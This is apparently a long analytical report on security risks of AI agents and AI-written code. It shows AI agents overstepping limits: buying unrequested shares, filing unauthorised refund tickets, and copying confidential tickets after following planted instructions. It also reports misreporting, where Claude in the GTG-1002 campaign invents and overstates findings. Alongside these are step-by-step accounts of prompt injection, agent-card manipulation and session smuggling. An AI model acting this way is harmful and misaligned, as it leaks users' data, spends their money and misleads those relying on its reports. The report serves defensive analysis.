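In a single system, the developer chooses which agents take part, but with A2A, agents read each other's agent cards to find partners that somebody else built. The host agent, which the user talks to, collects the cards of the agents it knows about. In a simple design, the software puts their names and descriptions into the host model's prompt along with the user's request, and the model picks an agent.

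This gives whoever writes a card some influence over the choice. The card's description sits in the prompt next to the host's instructions, so the model may treat it as one of them. *Agent In the Middle*, by a consultant at the security company LevelBlue, demonstrates the problem with four dummy agents. One repeated text, one reported the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth had a card that described it as able to do everything well and included an instruction to always choose it. When the consultant asked for the value of a pound in dollars, the host model's reasoning identified the currency agent as the direct match, but the model chose the fourth agent because its card described it as versatile and gave it priority.

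An attacker who wins tasks this way can read the data users send with them and return false results, such as a slightly wrong exchange rate. The attacker first has to get onto the host's list of agents, by breaking into an agent already there or adding a new one. LevelBlue's demonstration used a single question with canned replies, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often.

Qiao and colleagues measured how often the wording of an agent's card changes which agent a model chooses. They wrote 106 requests to book plane tickets and had GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model choose between similar booking agents. When one card contained the same description three times, the models chose it about 90% of the time. They chose a card with positive wording over one with negative wording about 98% of the time. Nobody would advertise an agent in negative terms, so a fairer test compared two descriptions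 of similar tone, and the models still chose the slightly more positive one 84% of the time. They also preferred the shorter of two names about 97% of the time. None of these cards needed to contain an order to the host, so a filter that looks for injected instructions might well miss them.

The host may also treat text in a card as an instruction and send the user's data to an address that the attacker controls, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes. The attacker then gets the data without being assigned the task.

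### Instructions slipped into a long exchange

Once the host has chosen an agent, the two may exchange many messages about one task. A2A keeps the history of the exchange, so either side can ask a question and pick up where it left off. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how a hostile agent could exploit this, using a technique the team called agent session smuggling.

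The demonstration used a financial assistant, which could see a user's portfolio and buy shares, and a research assistant controlled by the attacker. The user asked for news about the AI market, and the financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant. Before answering, the research assistant asked questions that looked like requests for clarification. The financial assistant's replies gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and its earlier conversation with the user. The research assistant then delivered the news. In a second test, the research assistant presented some extra steps as part of processing the request, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for.

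The researchers used a developer's view that showed the messages in between, but an ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news summary. Unlike a poisoned document, a hostile agent can read each reply and adjust its next message. Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself and had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. It considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents. Both demonstrations were single cases that the team designed, so they give no success rate.

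In a second study, Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, the attacker was an ordinary chatbot user. Unit 42 attacked Amazon's sample application for Bedrock, a cloud service on which companies can build a supervisor agent that delegates to several specialised agents. The application manages home energy use and has specialists for forecasting, solar panels and peak demand. Some Bedrock applications also have a router, which sends simple requests straight to a specialist.

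The attack had four stages. The researchers first checked whether the application had a router by sending a message that would get a different reply if it did. Next they identified the specialists. The supervisor was instructed not to reveal its agents or tools, so the researchers asked for a general account of what each helper could do and inferred their roles from that. They then worded a request so that it would reach the specialist they wanted, and told the supervisor to pass it on unchanged. In the last stage, the specialist acted on the request. The solar panel agent revealed the substance of its instructions, and the peak demand agent described its tools in detail. The solar panel agent also filed a support ticket asking for a refund and free credits for the attacker, although its ticket tool was only for technical problems it couldn't solve.

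Unit 42 ran these tests with Bedrock's protections switched off. When the built-in filter for prompt attacks was on, it stopped every attack, and the team found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. The ticket was also only a request for a refund, and whether anyone paid it would depend on who or what processed it. So the study mainly shows what can happen when a company builds on Bedrock and leaves the filter off.

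### Two failures in ServiceNow's assistant

ServiceNow sells software that companies use for IT requests and other internal work. In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that ServiceNow's AI platform, Now Assist, let a harmless-looking agent recruit a more powerful one. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the security company AppOmni, had found this in a test environment.

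Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator. One read and categorised IT tickets, and the other could read, create and change many kinds of records. He then created a low-privileged user who could write tickets but not read other people's, and wrote a ticket as this user. In the description, he instructed any agent reading the ticket to first copy in the text of a confidential ticket, and to look for another agent if it couldn't do this itself. When the administrator asked the first agent to handle the ticket, it recruited the second, which copied the confidential text into the ticket, where the low-privileged user could read it.

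AppOmni calls this a second-order prompt injection, because the instruction sat in a record until someone else's agent read it. The copying worked because Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of whoever starts the session, here the administrator. By default, agents deployed in the same place were also on the same team and could find each other. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email out the contents of records.

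ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello also said that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings. The attack only works when the agents' tools run without a person's approval. He advises companies to require approval for powerful tools and to put agents with different jobs in separate teams. AppOmni sells a product for monitoring these agents, so it benefits if the problem seems serious, but administrators can check the settings he describes themselves.

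In October 2025 Costello had reported a different flaw in the same platform. Some connections that let outside agents and chatbots reach ServiceNow's agents used the same secret key for every customer. Anyone with the key could impersonate any user by giving that person's email address, with no password or second check. AppOmni showed that an outsider could impersonate an administrator and have an agent create an account with full privileges. ServiceNow fixed the flaw a week after the report, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) lists it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

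### Who sent a request, and what they may have

The two ServiceNow cases have different causes. The flaw that ServiceNow fixed was a lack of authentication, meaning that the system did not establish who was making a request. The agent acted reasonably in obeying what appeared to be an administrator, and a model with better safety training would probably have obeyed too. The remedy was to make people prove who they were.

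The ticket case was a failure of authorisation, which means deciding whether someone may have what they ask for. The request came from a user who was not allowed to read the confidential ticket, but the system checked the permissions of the administrator, who was. Nobody had faked an identity. The rule from Willison and Bista, under which an agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, would have blocked the copying.

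Model training is a third cause. The ticket agent followed an instruction in a piece of data, and the orchestrators in Triedman and colleagues' study treated a false error as real. Better training could make both failures less common. But the experiments don't show how much of the problem training could solve, because they also varied the wording of requests, the agents' roles and their tools. A company that uses someone else's model can't retrain it, though it can change what each account is allowed to do.

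Signing agents' messages, as people often propose, lets the receiver verify the sender but doesn't show what prompted the message. In the lettings office described earlier, a stranger's email told the mail agent to request a tenant's bank details. If the mail agent signed that request, the internal agent would correctly conclude that the mail agent had sent it and that nobody had altered it. It would then send the bank details, which the mail agent would email to the stranger. To stop this, the office would need to record that a stranger's email started the request, and software in front of the database would have to check what a stranger may see.

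Signed agent cards have the same limit. They stop one agent from posing as another but, as Unit 42 acknowledges, they don't stop an attacker from taking over a trusted agent. The financial assistant could have verified the research assistant's card and still bought the shares.

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested signatures that also record where a message has been. In their six-agent system, these signatures cut successful injections between agents by 91%. Giving each agent only the tools its role required removed every route they had found to higher privileges. With these and two other defences, the overall success rate of their attacks fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Their workshop paper doesn't name the models or separate the effect of the signature from that of the record. They also report that attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more than 85% of the time when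 no other defence is in place.

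## Counting the flaws in AI-written code, 2025 to spring 2026

By 2025, agents were writing far more code at a time than the few lines Copilot suggested in 2021. Some people had taken up vibe coding, which means describing a program in ordinary language and using the model's code after reading little or none of it.

Researchers counted the flaws in three ways. They gave models tasks and checked the answers, searched real projects for flaws that AI tools had added, and traced publicly reported vulnerabilities back to the tool that wrote the faulty lines. Their headline figures range from 45% to a fraction of 1%, mainly because the percentages are shares of different things.

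### Veracode's 80 tasks

Veracode, which sells tools for finding software flaws, has run the same test repeatedly since July 2025. In the first round, more than 100 models introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025).

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks covering four languages and four types of flaw, with five tasks for each combination. Each task is an unfinished function with a comment describing what it should do, and the function can be completed in a safe or an unsafe way. The prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode runs its own static analyser on the output and counts the task as passed if the analyser doesn't find the flaw.

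By spring 2026 Veracode had tested over 150 models, and the average pass rate was still about 55%. Over roughly the same period, the share of output with correct syntax rose from about 50% to 95%. Veracode describes this as a gap between code that works and code that works securely, but code with correct syntax can still fail to do what it should, so the test doesn't show whether the programs worked.

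The results behind the average differ greatly between types of flaw. Cross-site scripting allows a visitor's input to run as code, and log injection allows that input to add false entries to a program's log.

| Type of flaw | Pass rate, spring 2026 | Pass rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 13% |

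Half of the tasks therefore test for two flaws that models rarely avoid. A model that got every SQL and cryptography task right and failed all the others would score 50%, so the long plateau near 55% partly reflects Veracode's choice of tasks. Veracode suggests that models fail on these two flaws because avoiding them requires following a visitor's input through many lines and files. The format may also contribute, since each task gives the model a single function, which doesn't show whether another part of the program has already cleaned the input.

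Results also varied by language, from 62% for Python to 29% for Java. Veracode suspects that models learned Java from public code that predates modern security practice. With equal numbers of tasks in each group, the averages over languages and over flaw types should both match the overall rate, but they are 51.5% and 49%. The breakdowns may cover a different set of models from the overall rate.

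Veracode also claims that nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known vulnerabilities. Its test doesn't show this because, like the 2021 Copilot researchers, Veracode tested only tasks where a flaw was likely to come up. The test is better suited to comparing models with each other or with their predecessors on the same tasks.

### Rebuilding features in real repositories

A coding agent can read other files, run tests and correct its mistakes, none of which Veracode's test allows. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested agents under more realistic conditions with SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 tasks from open-source projects. Each task is based on a feature that a human programmer had written with a vulnerability, which the project later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again. They then ran one set of tests to check whether the feature worked and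 another to check for the old vulnerability.

SWE-agent, an open-source harness, produced working code in 61% of the tasks when it ran Claude 4 Sonnet. But its code passed both the functional and the security tests in only 10.5% of the tasks, so about five in six of the working solutions were insecure. Adding vulnerability hints to the tasks did not solve the problem.

These failures are stronger evidence than an analyser's warnings, because the researchers ran each program and checked how it behaved. But they chose tasks that a person had already got wrong, so the original programmers scored zero by design, and the 10.5% doesn't show that agents are worse than people. Claude 4 Sonnet also dates from May 2025, and several generations of models have followed it. SusVibes does show that functional tests alone are a poor guide to security, because the insecure solutions passed them too.

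### What AI commits add and remove

Benchmarks leave out the people who choose, edit and review the code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines what gets into real projects, using 302,579 commits (recorded sets of changes) from 6,299 public GitHub repositories. Some AI tools sign their commits, for example by adding themselves as co-author, and the researchers used these signatures to find commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin.

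For each commit, the researchers ran the same static analysers on the versions of the changed files from before and after it. They counted a warning as an issue the commit introduced if it appeared only in the later version, on a line the commit had changed, and as fixed if it disappeared. This avoids blaming an AI tool for flaws that were already in the file.

The commits introduced 484,366 issues, but 89.3% of these were code smells, such as unused variables, which make a program harder to maintain without breaking it. Only 4.7% (22,687) were security issues, found in 5,142 commits, or 1.7% of the commits. Almost 60% of the security issues were warnings about file path handling or text formatting. Liu and colleagues count risky patterns as well as exploitable flaws, so some of these issues may never cause harm. In one of the more serious cases, Copilot put a user-supplied table name into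 a database query for a Microsoft project. The possible SQL injection flaw stayed in the repository for several weeks before the maintainer removed it.

Liu and colleagues found that AI commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed. Growing projects tend to gain flaws whoever writes the code, so judging the AI tools would require the same ratio for human commits. The study had no human baseline, and Liu and colleagues argue that a reliable one is hard to build because developers often use AI without leaving a trace.

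Of the issues the study tracked over time, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the repository. The proportion was about the same for issues more than nine months old. The 22.7% covers all types of issue, so the rate for security flaws could differ. Issues also counted as resolved if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file, so the other 77% were not all deliberate repairs. In a manual check of 99 issues, about 86% were real.

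### A comparison with human code

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared AI-written code with human code. They searched GitHub for comments in which developers credited a tool such as ChatGPT with the code, and worked out which function or file each comment referred to. They then matched each piece with up to two pieces of human code from the same repository, in the same language and of similar length where possible, all written before the project's first known use of AI.

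CodeQL, the analyser used in the 2021 Copilot study, raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.514 and 0.52. The human code also contained more passwords and keys written directly into the program.

The lower total for AI code is weak evidence about its security, because the two most common alerts concerned unused or ineffective code. These two made up 44.6% of the alerts for AI code and 51.0% for human code. If those shares apply to the overall totals, they account for about 70% of the gap between the two groups. High-risk alerts matter more to an intruder. AI code had a higher rate of them than human code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and a lower rate in C++, Java and Python.

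This is the best evidence here that AI code in real projects is, on average, about as safe as the human code around it. But people selected and often edited the AI code in the sample, and those who credit ChatGPT in a comment may be more careful than those who don't. Developers may also have kept AI away from the riskiest work, which matching by language and length can't fully correct for. The sample ends in December 2025 and is mostly code from general chatbots, so it is weaker evidence about agents that write whole applications. Mao and colleagues also found that commits with AI code were smaller than human ones but needed more follow-up changes over the next 90 days.

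### Tracing a vulnerability to the tool that wrote it

Neither repository study shows how many flaws became known vulnerabilities. In May 2025, the Systems Software & Security Lab at Georgia Tech started its Vibe Security Radar to find out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* describes the method. The researchers collect advisories from public databases, including the CVE catalogue, and find the commit that fixed each vulnerability. They then trace the project's history back to the commit that introduced the vulnerability. If that commit carries an AI tool's signature, AI agents examine the repository to decide whether the AI-written code contributed to the flaw.

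Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* attributed 6 of the CVEs published in January 2026 to AI tools, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The latest total found on the Radar is 78, covering 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, with 43 rated critical or high. *Vibe Coding*, an article in the Italian magazine Panorama that discusses research from July 2026, still gives that total and end date.

The Radar's monthly counts rose sixfold, but they don't show whether AI-written code became more dangerous. The Radar doesn't track how many lines AI tools wrote or how many vulnerabilities people introduced in the same amount of code. If AI tools wrote six times as much code and it was as safe as before, the count would still rise sixfold. The count would also grow for a while even if AI tools stopped writing code, because researchers take time to find vulnerabilities in existing code.

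Dividing the total by the number of advisories doesn't give a useful rate either. The 78 cases are 0.17% of the 46,831 advisories the Radar had scanned, but only 24% of the advisories came with a fix that the researchers could trace. Many of the rest may concern code that is years old. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the count was a lower bound, and that failing to detect AI in the other cases didn't mean a person had written the code.

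The Radar also depends on signatures. Claude Code appears most often partly because, as Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine, it always leaves a signature, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave none. Ranking tools by number of CVEs would therefore penalise those that leave signatures. People can also remove signatures. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent written largely by vibe coding, had more than 300 security advisories, but Zhao's team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them.

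Zhao estimates that the real number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. It is surely higher, since the method misses AI-written code without a signature. How much higher is much less certain, because the estimate relies on projects like OpenClaw, and few projects have so much AI code with so few signatures left. OpenClaw also supplied about a quarter of the 74 cases confirmed by the time of Zhao's interview, and five of the ten most recent entries on the dashboard. Part of the rise in early 2026 may therefore come from people looking closely at one popular program.

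The individual entries are more informative than the trend. Each one documents a flaw in software that people could install and includes enough evidence for others to check the attribution. But the dashboard carries a warning that its results may contain errors, and it lists a language model, GPT-5.4, as the verifier of its recent entries.

### Whether newer models write safer code

In July 2026, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) still found no meaningful improvement in the security of AI-written code. The average pass rate was 56%, and GPT-5.5 ranked first at 68%. Three months later, Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62% across 18 models and called it the first meaningful gain since the series began. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%, which the company called a record.

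The record raised the best score by only one point in a year, the equivalent of less than one task in 80. In its October 2025 test, Veracode (2025) had given GPT-5 Mini 72% and GPT-5 70%.

The average could also have risen because the models tested changed, since July's ranking included only 11 models. The October results include five models along with their predecessors, and comparing those pairs is a fairer check.

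| Older model | Pass rate | Newer model | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7-Max | 50% | Qwen 3.8-Max | 68% |
| Grok 4.6 | 58% | Grok 4.7 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 70% | GPT-6-Sol | 73% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% |

The newer model did better in all five, by 8 points on average. Two of the gains are small enough to be noise, but the pattern suggests that progress in 2026 was real and came more from other developers catching up with the leaders than from the leaders improving.

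Veracode attributes most of the gain to cross-site scripting, where the pass rate reached 18%, but its published figures can't account for a six-point rise. The four flaw types in the earlier table average 50.5% in October, far below 62%, so the table's figures probably include older models. With equal numbers of tasks per flaw, a model that scored 73% must have passed at least 46% of the cross-site scripting and log injection tasks combined, even if it passed all the others. The leading models are therefore well above the averages for these two flaws.

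The release date also matters less than whether the model reasons step by step before it answers. TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing*, written by a Veracode executive, reports that the reasoning versions of GPT-5 scored 70% or more, while GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason first, scored 52%. Across all models in July 2026, the gap was smaller, with reasoning models at 56% and the others at 51%. Veracode thinks reasoning works like an internal code review. That is plausible, but the two kinds of model may also differ in other ways.

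In November 2026, Secure Code Warrior, a company that sells training in secure coding, also reported that models had improved over the previous 12 months. It ran more than 30 models inside a harness, as people do in practice, and had them build over 15,000 applications in 11 languages. The models produced between 0.24 and 3.66 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of code.

The two companies disagree about which models are safest. In Veracode's test, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the cheaper GPT-6-Luna by 73% to 66%. Secure Code Warrior gave Opus 5.5 a mean risk score of 43.6 and GPT-6-Luna 19.4, where lower is better. Veracode checks whether one short function contains one particular flaw. Secure Code Warrior checks whole applications, where a model can make many more kinds of mistake and has more chances to make them if it builds more features. Counting flaws per 1,000 lines has its own problem, since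 a model can lower the count by writing longer code with the same number of flaws.

Secure Code Warrior compares its results with a Stanford figure of roughly 0.08 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in human-only commits. It acknowledges that the methods differ, and the comparison is worth little because its own study examined new applications, not commits. Mao and colleagues ran the same analyser on AI-written and human-written code and found almost no difference in high-risk alerts. Both companies benefit if customers worry about AI code, though that gives neither a reason to report the improvement they found.

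So the newest models probably write fewer flaws of the types in these tests than the 2025 models did. It is less clear whether they are better at deciding who should have access to what, which Veracode doesn't test.

### More code with fewer flaws per line

Even if models keep improving, the total number of flaws can rise. The number that reach users depends on three quantities:

flaws released = lines written × flaws per line × share missed in review

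In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a company adopts coding agents and triples its code output. The agents write 40% fewer flaws per line than its programmers did, but reviewers have three times as much code to read and miss a slightly larger share of the flaws.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lines written per month | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Flaws per 1,000 lines | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Flaws written | 100 | 180 |
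| Share missed in review | 50% | 60% |
| Flaws released | 50 | 108 |

The code is safer line for line, but the company releases more than twice as many flaws as before. If reviewers had kept missing 50%, the company would still have released 90 flaws. The safer code would have kept the total from rising only if output had grown by less than about two-thirds, because 1 ÷ 0.6 is about 1.67.

The same calculation applies to Veracode's October result, in which the average failure rate fell from 44% to 38%. If flaws per line in real projects fell by the same proportion, about 16% more code would bring the total number of flaws back to its earlier level.

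Researchers have only partial evidence for each quantity. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) says that AI writes about half of all committed code in organisations that have adopted AI coding tools. This share doesn't measure the growth in total output, which the formula requires, because a line written by an agent may replace one that a programmer would otherwise have written. Zhao's figure, that Claude Code alone accounted for over 4% of public commits on GitHub in early 2026, has the same limitation.

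Panorama describes a study in which 44 professional developers did security tasks with and without Copilot. Copilot improved some aspects of how the code worked, but it didn't significantly improve the developers' use of security functions, and many failed to notice that their solutions were still insecure. This suggests that people don't reliably catch the model's mistakes, but it doesn't show how the share of mistakes they miss changes when they have three times as much code to review. The formula also treats all flaws alike, though a company would rather have ten forged log entries than one exposed customer database.

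A rise in total flaws is quite possible, but no one has measured all three relevant quantities in the same organisations: how much code they merge, how many flaws their reviewers catch and how many turn up later. A company could find its own answer by recording all three.

### Moltbook's open database

In many of the flaws that let intruders into AI-built applications, the application never checks whether someone is allowed to do what they ask. These flaws are simpler than cross-site scripting, and several cases on the Radar are of this type. In MyTube, a video application, a stranger could register a login credential and become an administrator without signing in. One OpenClaw plugin had a list of people allowed to send it messages, but accepted messages from anyone if the list was empty. Another plugin identified people by display name, which anyone could change to match a name on the list.

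Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had not written any of its code himself. Within days of the launch, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that a missing check let anyone read its database.

The site kept its data with Supabase, a hosted database service that browsers can query directly. The code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser contained a Supabase key. That key is meant to be public and only identifies the application. Row-level security rules in the database are supposed to decide which records each visitor may see. Moltbook had no such rules, so the public key gave access to everything.

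Wiz found access tokens for about 1.5 million agents, around 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents. Some of the messages contained keys for other services. Visitors could also change records, including posts. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of Wiz's report.

Anyone who copied an agent's token could have posted as that agent, and anyone who edited a post could have planted instructions for the agents that read it. A flaw in the program's code and settings had therefore made attacks between agents possible. Wiz described what an intruder could have done rather than an attack it had seen.

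The methods described above could easily have missed this flaw. None of Veracode's four flaw types covers missing authorisation. An analyser reading the website's code would have found a key that was allowed to be there, and the missing rule belonged in the database, not in that code. A flaw in a privately run website wouldn't normally get a CVE. Functional tests would probably have passed, since everyone who was supposed to see a record could see it.

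It is debatable how much of this was the AI's fault. Human programmers have also left plenty of databases open, and Schlicht could have had someone check the settings before launch. But a person who sets up access rules by hand has to know they exist, while a vibe coder can launch a working site without learning that the database needs them.

Flaws like Moltbook's had appeared earlier in applications made with Lovable, a service that builds web applications from a description, often with Supabase as the database. In spring 2025, Matt Palmer and a colleague at Replit, a Lovable competitor, examined 1,645 applications from Lovable's public showcase. They found 170, about 10%, with missing or inadequate access rules that let outsiders read data such as names, email addresses, financial details and secret keys for other services.

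This flaw did get a CVE, because it concerned how Lovable's product built applications for many customers. Lovable disputed the entry, saying that customers are responsible for protecting their own application's data. That may be true under its terms of service, but some customers chose Lovable because they can't program, and they are unlikely to know what a row-level security rule is. The 10% figure comes from applications that people chose to display, so it may not hold for everything built with Lovable.

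### Packages that do not exist

An agent can also make a program unsafe by what it installs. Most programs rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that developers download from public registries. Lanyado had found that AI assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker could register those names.

This attack is worth the trouble only if models invent the same names repeatedly. To test this, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples for *We Have a Package for You!* (2024) and checked the recommended packages. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The researchers then took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same name came back all ten times. An attacker could therefore collect likely names by asking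 a model ordinary programming questions.

Those models are now old, and the rates for current ones may be much lower. Agents have also changed the consequences of the mistake. When an assistant suggested a package, a programmer had to install it and might have looked it up first. An agent can install it without that check. The installation fails if nobody has registered the name, and the agent can then correct the mistake. But if an attacker has registered it, the attacker's code runs with whatever access the agent's account has.

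## Intrusions run by agents and the speed of lateral movement, from November 2025

A malicious package or an open database often gives an intruder only a foothold, and the data they want may be several systems away. In November 2025, Anthropic described a group that had used agents for most of the work of reaching such data. Incident responders, the companies that investigate break-ins, were also reporting that intruders moved faster every year. Agents can speed up an intrusion in two separate ways, but much of the acceleration came before either was common, so agents are not the full explanation.

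Using agents is one way attackers can move through a network faster. An intruder working by hand runs a command, reads the output and decides what to run next. He spends much of his time reading and deciding, and can follow only a few leads at once. An agent does both in seconds, and ten agents can try ten routes at the same time.

The other way is through the victim's agents. An agent may hold access tokens that work on several systems and stay valid between tasks. An intruder who manipulates the agent, as the stranger did in the lettings office, or copies its tokens can reach those systems directly, without going through the ones in between. The agent's ordinary work also varies from hour to hour, so an odd query from its account is less likely to stand out. This helps intruders whether they use agents or type every command themselves.

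### How the speed adds up

A simple model keeps the two causes apart. A hop is a move from one system or account to the next.

- h is the number of hops between the intruder's first foothold and the data he wants.
- r is the number of routes he has to try at each hop before one works.
- a is the time each attempt takes, including reading the result and choosing what to try next.
- k is the number of attempts he makes at the same time.

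Each hop takes r × a / k, so the whole journey takes

T = h × r × a / k

The intruder gets the data if T is shorter than D, the time from first access until the defenders shut him out. The breakout time covers only the first hop. The attacker's agents lower a and raise k, while the victim's agents mainly lower h.

The numbers in this example are invented. A company needs five hours to notice and shut out an intruder. Its customer database is four hops from the intruder's foothold, and each hop takes 12 attempts. A human attacker makes one attempt at a time and spends 10 minutes on each, so a hop takes two hours. An attacker's agents make four attempts at a time and spend one minute on each, so a hop takes three minutes. In the second column of the table, the company also runs an agent whose token opens the database, and an intruder who uses it needs only two hops.

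| | Four hops | Two hops, using the victim's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Person working by hand | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Attacker's agents | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |

The person succeeds only in the second column, although he works no faster there. The attacker's agents succeed in both. The breakout time is two hours for the person and three minutes for the agents in both columns, so it reflects only the first cause. If the victim's agent fetches the data with its own token, the intruder may never move to another machine, in which case there is no breakout time to measure.

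The outcome also depends on D. If the company needed a whole day to shut intruders out, all four intrusions would succeed and the agents' speed would make no difference. If it could do so within five minutes, all four would fail. D depends partly on how the intruder behaves. A person and the agents both need 48 attempts for the four-hop intrusion, but the person spreads them over eight hours and the agents make them in 12 minutes, so a monitoring system is more likely to notice the agents.

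### Breakout times and their causes

The best-known figures come from CrowdStrike, a security company that introduced breakout time as a measure in 2018. The average that year was 118 minutes (Columbus, 2026, *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*). It was 98 minutes in 2021 and 48 minutes in 2024 (Kiteworks, *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report*). For 2025, CrowdStrike (2026) reported an average of 29 minutes and a fastest case of 27 seconds. The recent averages cover intrusions by criminals rather than governments, which CrowdStrike calls eCrime.

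CrowdStrike attributes the latest fall in average breakout time to AI, but the average had already halved between 2021 and 2024, before anyone had documented an intrusion run mainly by agents. It fell by about 21% a year over that period and by 40% in 2025, so something may have changed in 2025, though an average over all cases can't show what. Agents running whole intrusions probably don't explain most of the change, because Anthropic believed the campaign it detected in September 2025 was the first of its kind. Attackers may instead have got more help from chatbots and scripts.

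The 27-second record is no better as evidence. In September 2026 CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said it was "human speed with better tools" and that he had been wrong to call it machine speed.

Figures from other responders also don't establish the cause. ReliaQuest, another security company, put the average breakout time for 2025 at 34 minutes, 29% faster than the year before, and its fastest case at four minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026). ReliaQuest credits automation and AI, and says that 80% of ransomware groups used one or both, but that figure doesn't distinguish ordinary scripts from agents.

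Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, found that the median time between one group breaking in and handing its access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes the drop partly to the fact that the first group now often installs the second group's malware before the handover, which doesn't require AI.

These companies all drew their figures from their own cases, and they sell protection against fast intrusions. The mix of cases can also change from year to year. Still, CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest reached similar averages from different sets of customers, so the acceleration is probably real. It coincides with the spread of agents, but none of these figures shows that agents caused it.

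### GTG-1002

The evidence of what agents did is much better for the campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

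The operators connected Claude Code to standard security-testing tools through MCP servers. Their software divided each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave the jobs to separate sub-agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the sub-agent doing it lacked the context that could have raised suspicion, as in the 2025 experiments on messages between agents. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

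Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pace and volume of requests and the patterns of activity. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions: whether to move from scouting to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials and what data to take.

| Stage | Model's work | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw, exploit it and explore the system | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
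| Take and sort the contents of a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

At its peak, the campaign made several requests per second. But the stages took hours, and Anthropic gives no breakout time, so the case doesn't show that a single intrusion went faster than a skilled person could have managed. The clearest advantage of using agents was that they saved labour. An operator who spends 10 minutes reviewing four hours of the agents' work could in principle supervise more than 20 intrusions at once.

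The model also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and reported public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check every result, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic could see the requests to its own model, so it is a good source on how the work was divided between the model and its human operators. But it is also the only source for most of the details, and it has an interest in showing that it catches misuse and in presenting its models as useful to defenders.

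### Agent-run intrusions in 2026

In early 2026, a report by the security company Sophos still described fully autonomous attacks as a future threat, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. This was consistent with GTG-1002, where people approved the main steps. By July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face with no operator typing commands, but they had escaped from a company's own test. Werner's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* discusses this intrusion.

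The most direct evidence of criminal use is CrowdStrike's October 2026 study of four attackers active between May and August. All four had left the software that ran their agents in folders open to the internet, so CrowdStrike could see that agents had done the work. CrowdStrike found Claude Code in every case. The sample is small and consists of attackers careless enough to expose their tools.

One of them broke into at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina. A supervisor agent chose each task and an executor agent carried it out. Columbus reports that in one network, 29 seconds after a defence blocked the first attempt, the agent tried a different route to the domain controller, the server that manages accounts for the whole network. Seventeen minutes later it had five password hashes (scrambled passwords). The 29 seconds correspond to *a* in the model, and an agent was plainly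 responsible for them.

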